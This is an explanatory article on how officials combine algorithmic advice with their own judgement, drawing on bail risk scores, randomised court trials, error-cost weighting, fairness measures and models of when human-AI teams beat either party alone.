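# Human-AI joint decision-making in public policy: how algorithmic advice and human judgement combine

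## How officials and algorithms share a decision

In human-AI joint decision-making in public policy, advisory software gives an official a score, a recommendation or an argument about a case or a question, and the official makes the decision. Judges read risk scores before they set bail, caseworkers read them before they open an investigation, and civil servants put policy questions to chatbots. Researchers in statistics, economics, psychology and public administration study whether this advice improves officials' decisions. Much of their best evidence comes from American criminal courts.

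### One bail hearing

Dane County, Wisconsin, was the site of a randomised trial of algorithmic advice to judges. At an arrestee's first appearance hearing there, the judge must choose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit before release. Because the arrestee has not yet been convicted, there is broad agreement that jail before trial needs a good reason.

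Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the information the judge has. A police officer's sworn affidavit recounts the incident. The defence attorney may mention how long the arrestee has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there. The prosecutor sometimes adds details about the arrest or the arrestee's criminal history.

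The advisory system adds a printout with the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that courts in several American states use. To produce it, a court employee looks up nine facts, including the arrestee's age, pending charges, past convictions and past failures to appear. The assessment does not use race or gender. Each fact earns points, which convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent arrest. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that helps courts use the tool, the missed-court score is based on only four facts: a pending charge, any prior conviction, a failure to appear in the past two years, and an older failure to appear.

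A local policy table then turns the scores into a recommendation, either signature bond or cash bail. Courts, prosecutors and public defenders in each place choose that table together. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that the scoring is the same everywhere but the tables differ, so arrestees with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties.

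The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The choice between a signature bond and cash bail does not fully determine who is released. Some arrestees pay their cash bail and go home, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or another authority has asked the jail to hold them. Among 1,891 arrestees whom Imai and colleagues followed for a year, about 29% missed a court date, 28% had new criminal activity on record, and 6% had new violent activity.

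### Forms of advice

The PSA printout contains two forms of advice, a risk score and a recommendation. A risk score, such as 4 out of 6, is only an estimate, and the official still has to decide how much risk is too much. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, because data can show that an arrestee has a 20% chance of rearrest but not whether 20% counts as high. A recommendation relies on a threshold that someone chose beforehand, so a judge who follows it is following that person's policy as well as the statistics.

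A ranked list puts cases in order so that officials with limited time can start at the top. A city might give its food inspectors a list of restaurants sorted by predicted violations, and a police face-recognition search produces a set of possible matches for a photograph. Such lists mainly influence which cases officials look at. An inspector can disagree with the list about the first restaurant but may never look at the four-hundredth, so errors near the bottom tend to go unnoticed.

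A conversation with a chatbot is the least structured form. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which produces text in answer to a prompt. Some officials already use such tools in policy work. The advice changes with the wording of the question, and it can include reasons, objections and replies to follow-up questions. Often there is no single recommendation on file, so it is hard to establish later whether the official followed the advice.

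All of these differ from full automation, in which the software's output takes effect without anyone choosing it, as when a tax authority's computer issues a penalty for a late return. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives agencies there a reason to keep an official involved. The distinction is less clear in practice than in law. A caseworker who has two minutes per file and approves every recommendation is formally the decision-maker, but the results will look much like automation.

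### Better than the judge, or better than both

A full evaluation compares three ways of deciding: human-alone, algorithm-alone and human-with-algorithm. For example, a judge might make the wrong bail decision in 30% of cases when working alone and in 27% with the algorithm's advice, while the algorithm's recommendations would be wrong in 25% if they took effect directly.

With the algorithm's advice, this judge makes three fewer errors in every hundred hearings. This is augmentation, which means that the person with the algorithm does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with the algorithm also does better than the algorithm alone. Here that would require an error rate below 25%, which the judge does not reach, so the example shows augmentation but not synergy.

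The 27% also shows that the judge in the example is barely better than chance at telling which recommendations to take. The decision has only two options, so whenever the judge and the algorithm disagree, exactly one of them is right. A judge who kept every decision that matched the recommendation and tossed a coin over the rest would end up halfway between 30% and 25%, at 27.5%.

Experiments have found both augmentation and synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of such experiments, describes one that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is augmentation but not synergy. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which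 is synergy.

Which standard to apply depends on whether the algorithm could decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the law requires a judge to set bail, the practical comparison is between 27% for the judge with the algorithm and 30% for the judge alone. The 25% for the algorithm alone is still useful because it shows how much good advice goes unused.

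*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes synergy as well documented when someone combines independent human and AI judgements statistically. Researchers understand much less well when and why it arises if a person reads the AI's output and then decides, as officials do.

### Following advice and departing from it

The best argument for a human decision-maker is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person sees but the algorithm's data leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, which a judge can notice in the courtroom but which do not appear in the recorded charges and convictions. However, the judge also picks up cues that carry little information, such as demeanour, and may decide differently when tired. The additional information therefore helps only if the judge can sort the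 useful facts from the rest.

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as a signature bond for an arrestee for whom the system recommends cash bail. Overrides are common. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Dane County, a judge who saw the recommendation departed from it in 232 of 948 cases, or about a quarter, and was more lenient than the recommendation in 162 of those. In cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it about 30% of the time, so most of the agreement would have happened without any advice.

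Overriding an algorithm's advice can be right or wrong, and so can following it. Automation bias is following automated advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a detective arrests the man a face search picked out despite his solid alibi. British police inspectors raised a similar concern in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. It adds that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in the United States in recent years. These cases make automation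 bias plausible but do not measure it. Measuring it would require knowing what contrary evidence the officers had, and how often other officers checked a bad match and dropped it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than human judgement. For example, an admissions officer at a state university might see an accurate formula misjudge one applicant, then abandon it for her own less accurate forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found this pattern in experiments where participants could tie a bonus to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

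Many officials probably practise selective adherence, following advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to trust. Selten and colleagues point out that officers like these may catch some faulty advice, but that a fair system will do little to correct their biases because they will set aside advice that conflicts with them.

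When an algorithm's recommendation is correct, the case file seldom shows whether the caseworker weighed it before accepting it or would have accepted any recommendation. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to find out how good the advice was and what the caseworker would have decided without it.

### From Meehl's comparison to the advised official

Researchers were comparing human predictions with formulas long before courts had software. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study in which the sociologist Burgess counted favourable and unfavourable factors, 21 in total, for 3,000 offenders. His tally was far better than three prison psychiatrists at predicting who would fail on parole, and slightly worse at predicting who would succeed. The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, where "clinical" means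 a person's informal judgement and "statistical" means a fixed rule. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes his conclusion that the formulas did as well or better with a single exception. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) rescored as a tie one study that had favoured the clinicians, and counted 136 studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the person. On accuracy alone, governments had a case for handing many predictions to formulas, but they mostly kept the official and added the formula as advice. Imai and colleagues attribute this partly to a wish to preserve human agency and accountability. A judge, unlike a table of points, can answer for a decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) presents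 the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) as a tool that "does not replace judicial discretion."

Grove and Meehl rejected the idea that using both a formula and human judgement removes the need to choose between them. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school must still admit or reject him. An official advised by an algorithm faces the same choice whenever the two disagree. The older studies are a poor guide to how well officials make that choice, because they tested whether the formula or the person was more accurate.

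The first question is whether the advice improves decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate this from two questions easily confused with it: whether a score predicts well, and whether it predicts better than judges do. A score can do both and still leave decisions unchanged if judges disregard it. Bail is a comparatively good setting for studying whether advice helps, because a released arrestee either returns to court or does not. Even there the evidence is incomplete, since nobody observes what a person in jail would have done if released.

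The second question is how to tell whether algorithmic advice has helped when a decision is political and has no agreed right answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard the legal correctness of a judge's opinion as intrinsically hard to measure, and the quality of a minister's decision is often harder to measure. Suppose a minister asks a chatbot whether to abolish cash bail. Well-informed people disagree about this, partly over the facts and partly over how to weigh liberty against safety. If cash bail were abolished, court records could eventually show how many more people missed their hearings. They could not show whether that increase was acceptable, or whether the chatbot had helped the minister think about the question or had only moved the minister towards a different view.

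## Deciding what counts as a better decision

To test whether advice improves an official's decisions, researchers first have to define an improvement. For a bail judge, that means choosing an outcome, such as a missed court date, and a comparison, such as the same judge deciding without the advice. It also means deciding how bad each kind of error is, since jailing someone who would have returned to court is a different mistake from releasing someone who does not return. Researchers who skip this last step still weight the errors implicitly, usually by counting them all as equally bad.

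Synergy requires the advised person to beat both the unaided person and the algorithm. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that this standard is relative, so poor decisions can still meet it. If a judge is wrong in 50% of cases, the algorithm in 48%, and the judge with the algorithm in 46%, there is synergy even though the court still gets nearly half its cases wrong. Ferrario and colleagues add that an average gain can hide worse errors for one group of people, and that the usual measure ignores the time and effort the gain took.

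### Three questions about a risk score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare their three questions about a score to the stages of drug testing. Asking whether the score predicts well is like an early safety trial, asking whether it predicts better than the judge is like a medium-sized trial against current practice, and asking whether the judge decides better with it is like a large trial of whether patients get better. Courts started using scores before the last stage was done. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) report in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that more than 66 million people lived in places using the PSA, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County experiment as the first randomised field trial of how such scores affect judges.

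The usual measure of how well a tool predicts is the area under the curve (AUC). If one defendant who later missed court and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the tool gave the higher score to the one who missed court, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools rank such a pair correctly about two times in three.

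Researchers prefer the AUC to plain accuracy because a useless tool can be very accurate when the outcome is rare. In the slightly updated Dane County data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, only about 5% of arrestees had new violent activity on record, so a form that never flagged anyone for violence would have been right about 95% of the time. But the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool reported double everyone's true risk, 20% instead of 10% and 60% instead of 30%, its AUC would not change, and a judge who took the numbers at face value would jail far too many people. To catch such errors, researchers check calibration, for example whether about 20% of the defendants with a predicted 20% risk of missing court do miss it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration.

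A respectable AUC also doesn't show that the tool is better than the judge. Judges sometimes predict poorly. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in Essex County, New Jersey, in which judges recorded their predictions for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978, and the correlation between those predictions and reoffending over the next 20 years was only about 0.2. But a judge with good private information may be much harder to outperform. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would probably have produced more errors than the judge's own decisions.

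A tool that predicts more accurately than the judge may still not help, because the judge may override it mainly when the tool is right. But in the bird-classification experiment, people did better with an AI that was less accurate than they were, so a court that rejected a tool just because the judge predicts better could lose useful advice.

### Putting a cost on each error

A false negative is a release followed by the outcome the judge wanted to avoid, such as a missed court date. A false positive is the detention of someone who would have returned. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the two into a single loss, which in simplified notation is:

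Loss = FN + c × FP

FN and FP are the shares of all cases that end in a false negative and a false positive, and c is the weight given to one false positive relative to one false negative. If c is 2, one needless detention is as bad as two missed court dates. If c is 1, the loss is the proportion of wrong decisions.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. A lenient system makes 200 false negatives and 100 false positives per 1,000 cases. A strict one makes 120 false negatives but 220 false positives. Which is better depends on c:

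| Relative cost of a wrongful detention (c) | Loss per 1,000 cases, lenient system | Loss per 1,000 cases, strict system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 230 |
| 1 | 300 | 340 |
| 2 | 400 | 560 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses at c = 2/3. More data would make the error counts more precise but would not help anyone choose c.

People disagree widely about c, the harm of a false positive relative to that of a false negative. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer, which implies a c of at least 10 for criminal convictions. Estimates for risk assessment in criminal justice tend to put c below 1. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites figures that put a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive, which implies a c of 0.38 or lower.

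Ben-Michael and colleagues examined which values of c would favour the Dane County judge, working alone, over the PSA's recommendations, rather than choosing a single value. The judge was clearly better when c was at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for new violent crime. Below those values the data did not clearly favour either, and no value between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the PSA. If the estimates that Chouldechova cites apply to bail, only the mildest of them favours the judge on violent crime, and none settles the comparison on missed court dates.

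When the decision is cash bail rather than jail, this loss can count it as correct even if it prevents nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues define the right decision by what the arrestee would do on a signature bond, but some arrestees who would miss court on a signature bond would also miss it after paying cash bail. Separating them from the arrestees whom cash bail would deter requires stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions.

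### Selective labels

The loss formula requires knowing what each defendant would have done if released, but nobody knows this for those in jail. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the judge's decisions determine which outcomes a researcher can see. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) lists it as the first difficulty in comparing an algorithm with judges.

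Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants. A researcher wants to know whether an algorithm that also releases 700 would have chosen better. The two agree on most defendants but not all:

| Group | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, algorithm would release | 600 | 100 |
| Judge released, algorithm would jail | 100 | 40 |
| Judge jailed, algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |
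| Judge jailed, algorithm would jail | 200 | None, under either |

The judge's releases led to 140 missed court dates. The algorithm's releases would have led to 100 plus however many of the third group failed to return, so they would have led to fewer missed dates if that number is below 40.

The data alone allow any total from 100 to 200 for the algorithm, because they don't show how many of the third group would have missed court if released. A researcher could estimate that number from released defendants with the same age, charges and record. If 25% of those defendants missed court, the estimate for the third group is 25, which gives the algorithm a total of 125 and makes it look better than the judge. But the judge may have jailed the third group for a reason that is not in the data, perhaps because several of them said in court that they were about to leave the state. If 60 of them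 would have missed court, the algorithm's total is 160 and the judge was better.

Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against this shortcut for the same reason. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the judge has information the algorithm lacks, researchers can generally give only a range unless they add assumptions. A randomised trial partly avoids the problem by comparing similar groups of cases with and without the advice, and studies of court records do so by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

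*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge sets bail, the defendant then pays it or does not, so whose behaviour appears in the data depends partly on who has money. The missing outcomes also affect the tools, because developers can learn only from released defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) found in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* that correcting for these missing outcomes in New York City made the predictions more accurate.

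### Omitted payoffs

Even when every outcome is known, a comparison of decisions can be wrong because it measures too little. It may miss omitted payoffs, which are aims that the decision-maker rightly pursues but the algorithm's target leaves out.

Suppose an algorithm predicts only missed court dates, but the law also requires judges to consider violence. The judge and the algorithm would each release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and this time the researcher knows how every defendant would behave if released. The judge's releases lead to 120 missed court dates and 10 violent crimes, while the algorithm's lead to 100 missed court dates and 20 violent crimes. The algorithm does better on the outcome it predicts. But if one violent crime is as bad as five missed court dates, the total harm, counted in missed court dates, is 120 + 50 = 170 for the judge and 100 + 100 = 200 for the algorithm. The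 algorithm is better overall only if a violent crime is less than twice as bad as a missed court date, which few people would accept.

A reoffending score covers much less of a sentencing decision than of a pretrial one. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that a pretrial judge is supposed to consider a fairly narrow set of risks, while a sentencing judge also weighs culpability, remorse and what the offender deserves. A sentencing judge who departs from the score may be weighing one of those other factors rather than predicting badly.

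One partial remedy is to test the algorithm on outcomes it was not built to predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a New York algorithm that predicted missed court dates and also did better than judges on rearrest, violence and racial disparities. Those results make its advantage harder to explain away, but the test works only for aims that someone has measured. It also doesn't settle which aims should count. A judge who jails a defendant to avoid bad headlines has an aim that the score omits, but few people would want the evaluation to credit it.

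### Why two measures of fairness conflict

A total loss does not show who bears the errors. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, using records from Broward County, Florida. Chouldechova recounts their finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups, and both claims were correct.

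The false positive rate is the proportion of people who would not reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. Chouldechova connects them in one equation, where p is the base rate, meaning the share of the group that reoffends, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses:

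False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose an imaginary tool assesses 1,000 people from each group. In both groups it catches 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 60%). Among the black defendants, it correctly flags 306 of 510 reoffenders. For the PPV to be 60%, it must flag 510 people in all, so it wrongly flags 204 people, or 42% of the 490 who would not reoffend. Among the white defendants, it correctly flags 234 of 390 reoffenders and wrongly flags 156 people, or 26% of the 610 who would not reoffend.

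A designer could instead hold the false positive rate at 30% in both groups while still catching 60% of reoffenders in each. The high-risk label would then be right for 68% of the black defendants who received it and 56% of the white ones. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the label less seriously for a white defendant.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores as well as labels. If base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average in every group both for people who reoffend and for people who do not. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict.

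Mathematics cannot settle which measure to prioritise. Under equal predictive value, or predictive parity, a label means the same thing for every group. Under equal error rates, people who would not reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly labelled whatever their group, which seems especially important when the label can lead to jail. It matters less when a high score leads to help, such as extra support on probation, because a false positive then mostly wastes money. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Whoever is accountable for the policy should therefore make the choice, and evaluators should report both measures. Studies often report only one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a review finding pretrial tools generally comparable across racial groups relied on predictive parity, and that comparing error rates might have led to a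 different conclusion.

### Three kinds of public decision

The standards available to an evaluator depend on the kind of decision. Some decisions have an observable outcome, such as whether a defendant returns to court or whether a restaurant has a rat problem. The loss formula works well for these decisions once the researcher has dealt with missing outcomes and officials have chosen c. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates than in studies of rearrest, because courts record a missed date regardless of how many police officers are on patrol.

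Decisions about releasing defendants can be judged only by a disputed proxy, a measured outcome that stands in for the one people care about. The proxy is rearrest, and the outcome people care about is new crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that people who behave the same way may have different chances of arrest depending on where they live. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime, and the police arrest half of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A tool that learns from these rates will rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, and a judge who correctly treats the two groups alike will appear to be making mistakes.

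Child protection has a similar difficulty. An agency wants to prevent harm to children, but much abuse never reaches its files, so a developer may predict foster placement instead. Placement is partly the agency's own decision, so if a high score makes caseworkers more willing to remove a child, the score will look accurate whether or not the child was in danger. The best available standard is probably several proxies, including at least one that the agency does not produce, such as hospital records of injuries. If the advice looks helpful on one proxy and harmful on another, the evaluator should report both results.

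Other decisions depend on values, such as whether to abolish cash bail. Many decisions about individual cases also depend partly on values. A bail judge has to predict missed court dates, rely on rearrest as a rough guide to crime, and decide how much risk justifies jail. *Judging facts, judging norms* observes that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgements about bail and sentencing. An evaluator can score the prediction but has no outcome to score the judgement against.

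Synergy cannot be used to assess such judgements because, as Ferrario and colleagues note, computing it requires a known right answer. An evaluator can still check the facts behind the decision, for example by comparing a chatbot's forecast of missed hearings with court records from places that have abolished cash bail. The evaluator can also ask whether the minister who took the advice can state the best objections to the choice, and whether the choice fits the aims the minister gave beforehand. Another option is to compare the choice with the results of deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss a question using balanced briefing material. A minister could do well on all these tests and still reach a conclusion that many well-informed people reject.

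## When a person and an algorithm together beat either alone

A person and an algorithm can together do better than either alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can often tell which of them is right. If a judge and an algorithm make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other.

### A count of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a judge and an algorithm separately decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a researcher later learns the right answer to each one:

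| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 680 | 80 |
| Judge wrong | 120 | 120 |

Of 1,000 cases, the algorithm gets 800 right (80%) and the judge gets 760 right (76%). Both are right in 680 cases, and only one is right in another 200. A judge who always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would decide 880 cases correctly, so 88% is the highest accuracy anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers.

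The highest accuracy the judge and the algorithm could reach together would be lower if their errors overlapped more. If each were as accurate as before but both were wrong in 180 cases instead of 120, perfect choice between their answers would reach only 82%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on research that attributes synergy mainly to differences in information, abilities and errors, rather than to overall accuracy alone.

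Now suppose the judge sees the algorithm's answer before she makes her final decision. She keeps her own answer whenever the algorithm agrees with it, so only the 200 disagreements matter. Let a be the chance that she sides with the algorithm when it is right, and b the chance that she sides with it when it is wrong. The number of cases she decides correctly is:

680 + 120a + 80(1 − b)

Synergy requires this to be more than 800, the algorithm's own total. Subtracting 680 from both sides and rearranging gives:

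80(1 − b) > 120(1 − a)

There is synergy if more than half of the judge's overrides of the algorithm are right, because the overrides then correct more mistakes than they introduce.

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the judge makes 64 overrides, of which 40 are right and 24 are wrong. She decides 816 cases correctly, or 81.6%, which is synergy. If a = b = 0.6, she makes 32 right overrides and 48 wrong ones and decides 78.4% of cases correctly, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the algorithm.

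A judge for whom a and b are equal is no better at spotting good advice than one who tosses a coin, and she always ends up between 76% and 80%. She reaches exactly 80% if she follows the algorithm every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that deferring to an AI because of its better record may be appropriate but cannot produce synergy.

How often someone follows advice is therefore a poor guide to how well she uses it. The judge who reaches 81.6% accuracy sides with the algorithm in 136 of the 200 disagreements, or 68%. Another judge who sided with it in a random 68% of disagreements would reach only 78.7%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the accuracy people lose by following advice too much or too little from the accuracy they lose by failing to distinguish good advice from bad.

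A person's or a program's confidence can help show when they are right, if it is higher in those cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) examined pairs of people and image-classifying programs, and divided the pairs into thirds by how much the two members differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. The gain from combining them was 2.1% in the third that differed least and 5.8% in the third that differed most.

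The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, overrides that are right more than half the time may still not improve decisions overall.

### What happens when the algorithm improves

Suppose the court replaces the algorithm with a better one, while the judge's own accuracy stays at 76%. Both are now right in 730 cases, only the algorithm in 170, only the judge in 30, and neither in 70. The condition for synergy becomes:

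30(1 − b) > 170(1 − a)

If b is still 0.5, the judge corrects 15 of the algorithm's mistakes. Together they beat the algorithm alone only if she wrongly overrides it in fewer than 15 of the 170 cases where only the algorithm is right. She must therefore accept its correct advice in more than 91% of those cases, compared with 67% before.

| | First algorithm | Stronger algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 76% | 76% |
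| Algorithm alone | 80% | 90% |
| Perfect choice between them | 88% | 93% |
| Judge with the algorithm, if a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 | 81.6% | 88.1% |
| Value of a needed for synergy, if b = 0.5 | Above 67% | Above 91% |

A judge who treats the new advice the same way as the old now decides 88.1% of cases correctly. This is much better than before, but there is no longer any synergy, because the algorithm alone would be right 90% of the time. To beat it, she would have to accept more of its correct advice, since catching all its mistakes would only bring her to 89.6%.

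Better models therefore tend to increase augmentation while making synergy harder. How much harder depends on which mistakes the new model fixes. The stronger algorithm in this example correctly decides 50 of the 80 cases that only the judge used to get right. A different algorithm could also reach 90% by correctly deciding 100 of the 120 cases that both used to get wrong and none of the judge's 80. The ceiling would then be 98%, and the judge would need to accept correct advice 82% of the time. An agency that wants its staff to improve on the algorithm's decisions should ask which errors an upgrade removes as well as how many. It should also repeat its evaluation after the upgrade, since a result from the old model may no longer hold.

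### Why no fixed rule is always safe

To avoid depending on the judge's skill, a court might adopt a rule for combining the two opinions, such as averaging the estimates or following the more confident one. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no such rule is safe in every setting.

The analysis assumes that the person and the algorithm each give calibrated probabilities, so that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. A rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, always giving the same answer for the same pair. The aim is to minimise errors, with all errors counting equally.

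Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a much lower standard than synergy, but they show that the only rules that meet it always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging, majority votes and following the more confident party are therefore all unreliable in this sense.

A small example shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court, for 100 defendants:

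| Judge's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Defendants | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 15 | All miss court |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | All miss court |
| 20% | 20% | 60 | All return |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | All return |

The judge and the algorithm are both calibrated. The judge gives 25 of the 100 defendants a 60% chance of missing court, and 15 of them do. She gives the other 75 a 20% chance, and 15 of them do. The same numbers hold for the algorithm. If each predicts a missed date whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is correct for 75 of the 100 defendants.

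Averaging the estimates gives 40% for each of the 30 defendants on whom they disagree, so the court would predict that all 30 will return and be wrong about all of them. It would be right about only 60 defendants overall, fewer than either party would be alone. Following the more confident party gives the same result, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is.

The judge's estimates are accurate on average, but they don't show how accurate she is when the algorithm disagrees with her. Records of past cases could. In this example, they would show that defendants always miss their court date when the judge and the algorithm disagree and always return when the two agree, so a rule based on that pattern would be right about all 100 defendants.

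The theorem leaves a guarantee for only one kind of collaboration, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other corrects only obvious errors. If a calibrated person is completely certain, she is right whatever the algorithm's estimate, so it is safe to let her override it. For example, a food inspector can ignore a restaurant's high place on a ranked list if she knows that it has closed down. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the cases in which she is 95% sure and the algorithm disagrees may be the ones she tends to get wrong.

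The theorem does not show that collaboration usually fails, because a rule counts as unreliable if it fails in even one imaginable setting, and real courts may be nothing like the example above. Peng and colleagues also describe two conditions under which combining opinions can work well. One is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them, provided each is right more often than not. Courts cannot count on this, since the judge and the algorithm often use the same criminal record. The other condition is having data on how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes, which courts can collect, although the selective labels problem leaves gaps in it.

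### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can also mislead a judge who decides without a fixed rule. Suppose 20% of defendants miss court, and one defendant's two earlier missed dates raise the risk to 50%. The judge then sees a high risk score. If the score is high only because of the same two missed dates, it adds no information, and her estimate should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent evidence as strong as the missed dates, she will raise her estimate to 80%.

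Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues built a mathematical model of its effects in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In the model, the person and the algorithm each see some of the available clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, s, is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but ignores the overlap.

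The strength of a source is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let p be the strength of what everyone knew at the start, h that of the person's clues and m that of the algorithm's, and let T = p + h + m. The expected squared errors are:

Person alone: 1/(p + h)

Algorithm alone: 1/(p + m)

Person with the algorithm: 1/T + 2sm/T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Suppose p, h and m all equal 1. The person and the algorithm then each have an expected error of 0.5 when working alone. If half of the algorithm's clues are new to the person, their combined error is 0.44, so there is synergy. If only a fifth are new, the combined error is 0.51, so the advice makes the person slightly less accurate even though it contains new information.

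Amin and colleagues show that the best arrangement changes as the algorithm improves. The table applies their formulas to a person for whom p and h are both 1, and gives the range of m in which each arrangement is best:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with the algorithm is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
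| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Even weak advice helps when the overlap is below 50%. Above 50%, it does harm, and synergy appears only in a range that narrows as the overlap grows. In every row the algorithm alone eventually does best, as in the count of 1,000 cases. But this follows only if people keep failing to allow for the overlap correctly. Someone who did allow for it correctly would always gain from the advice, and the algorithm alone would never do better than the two together.

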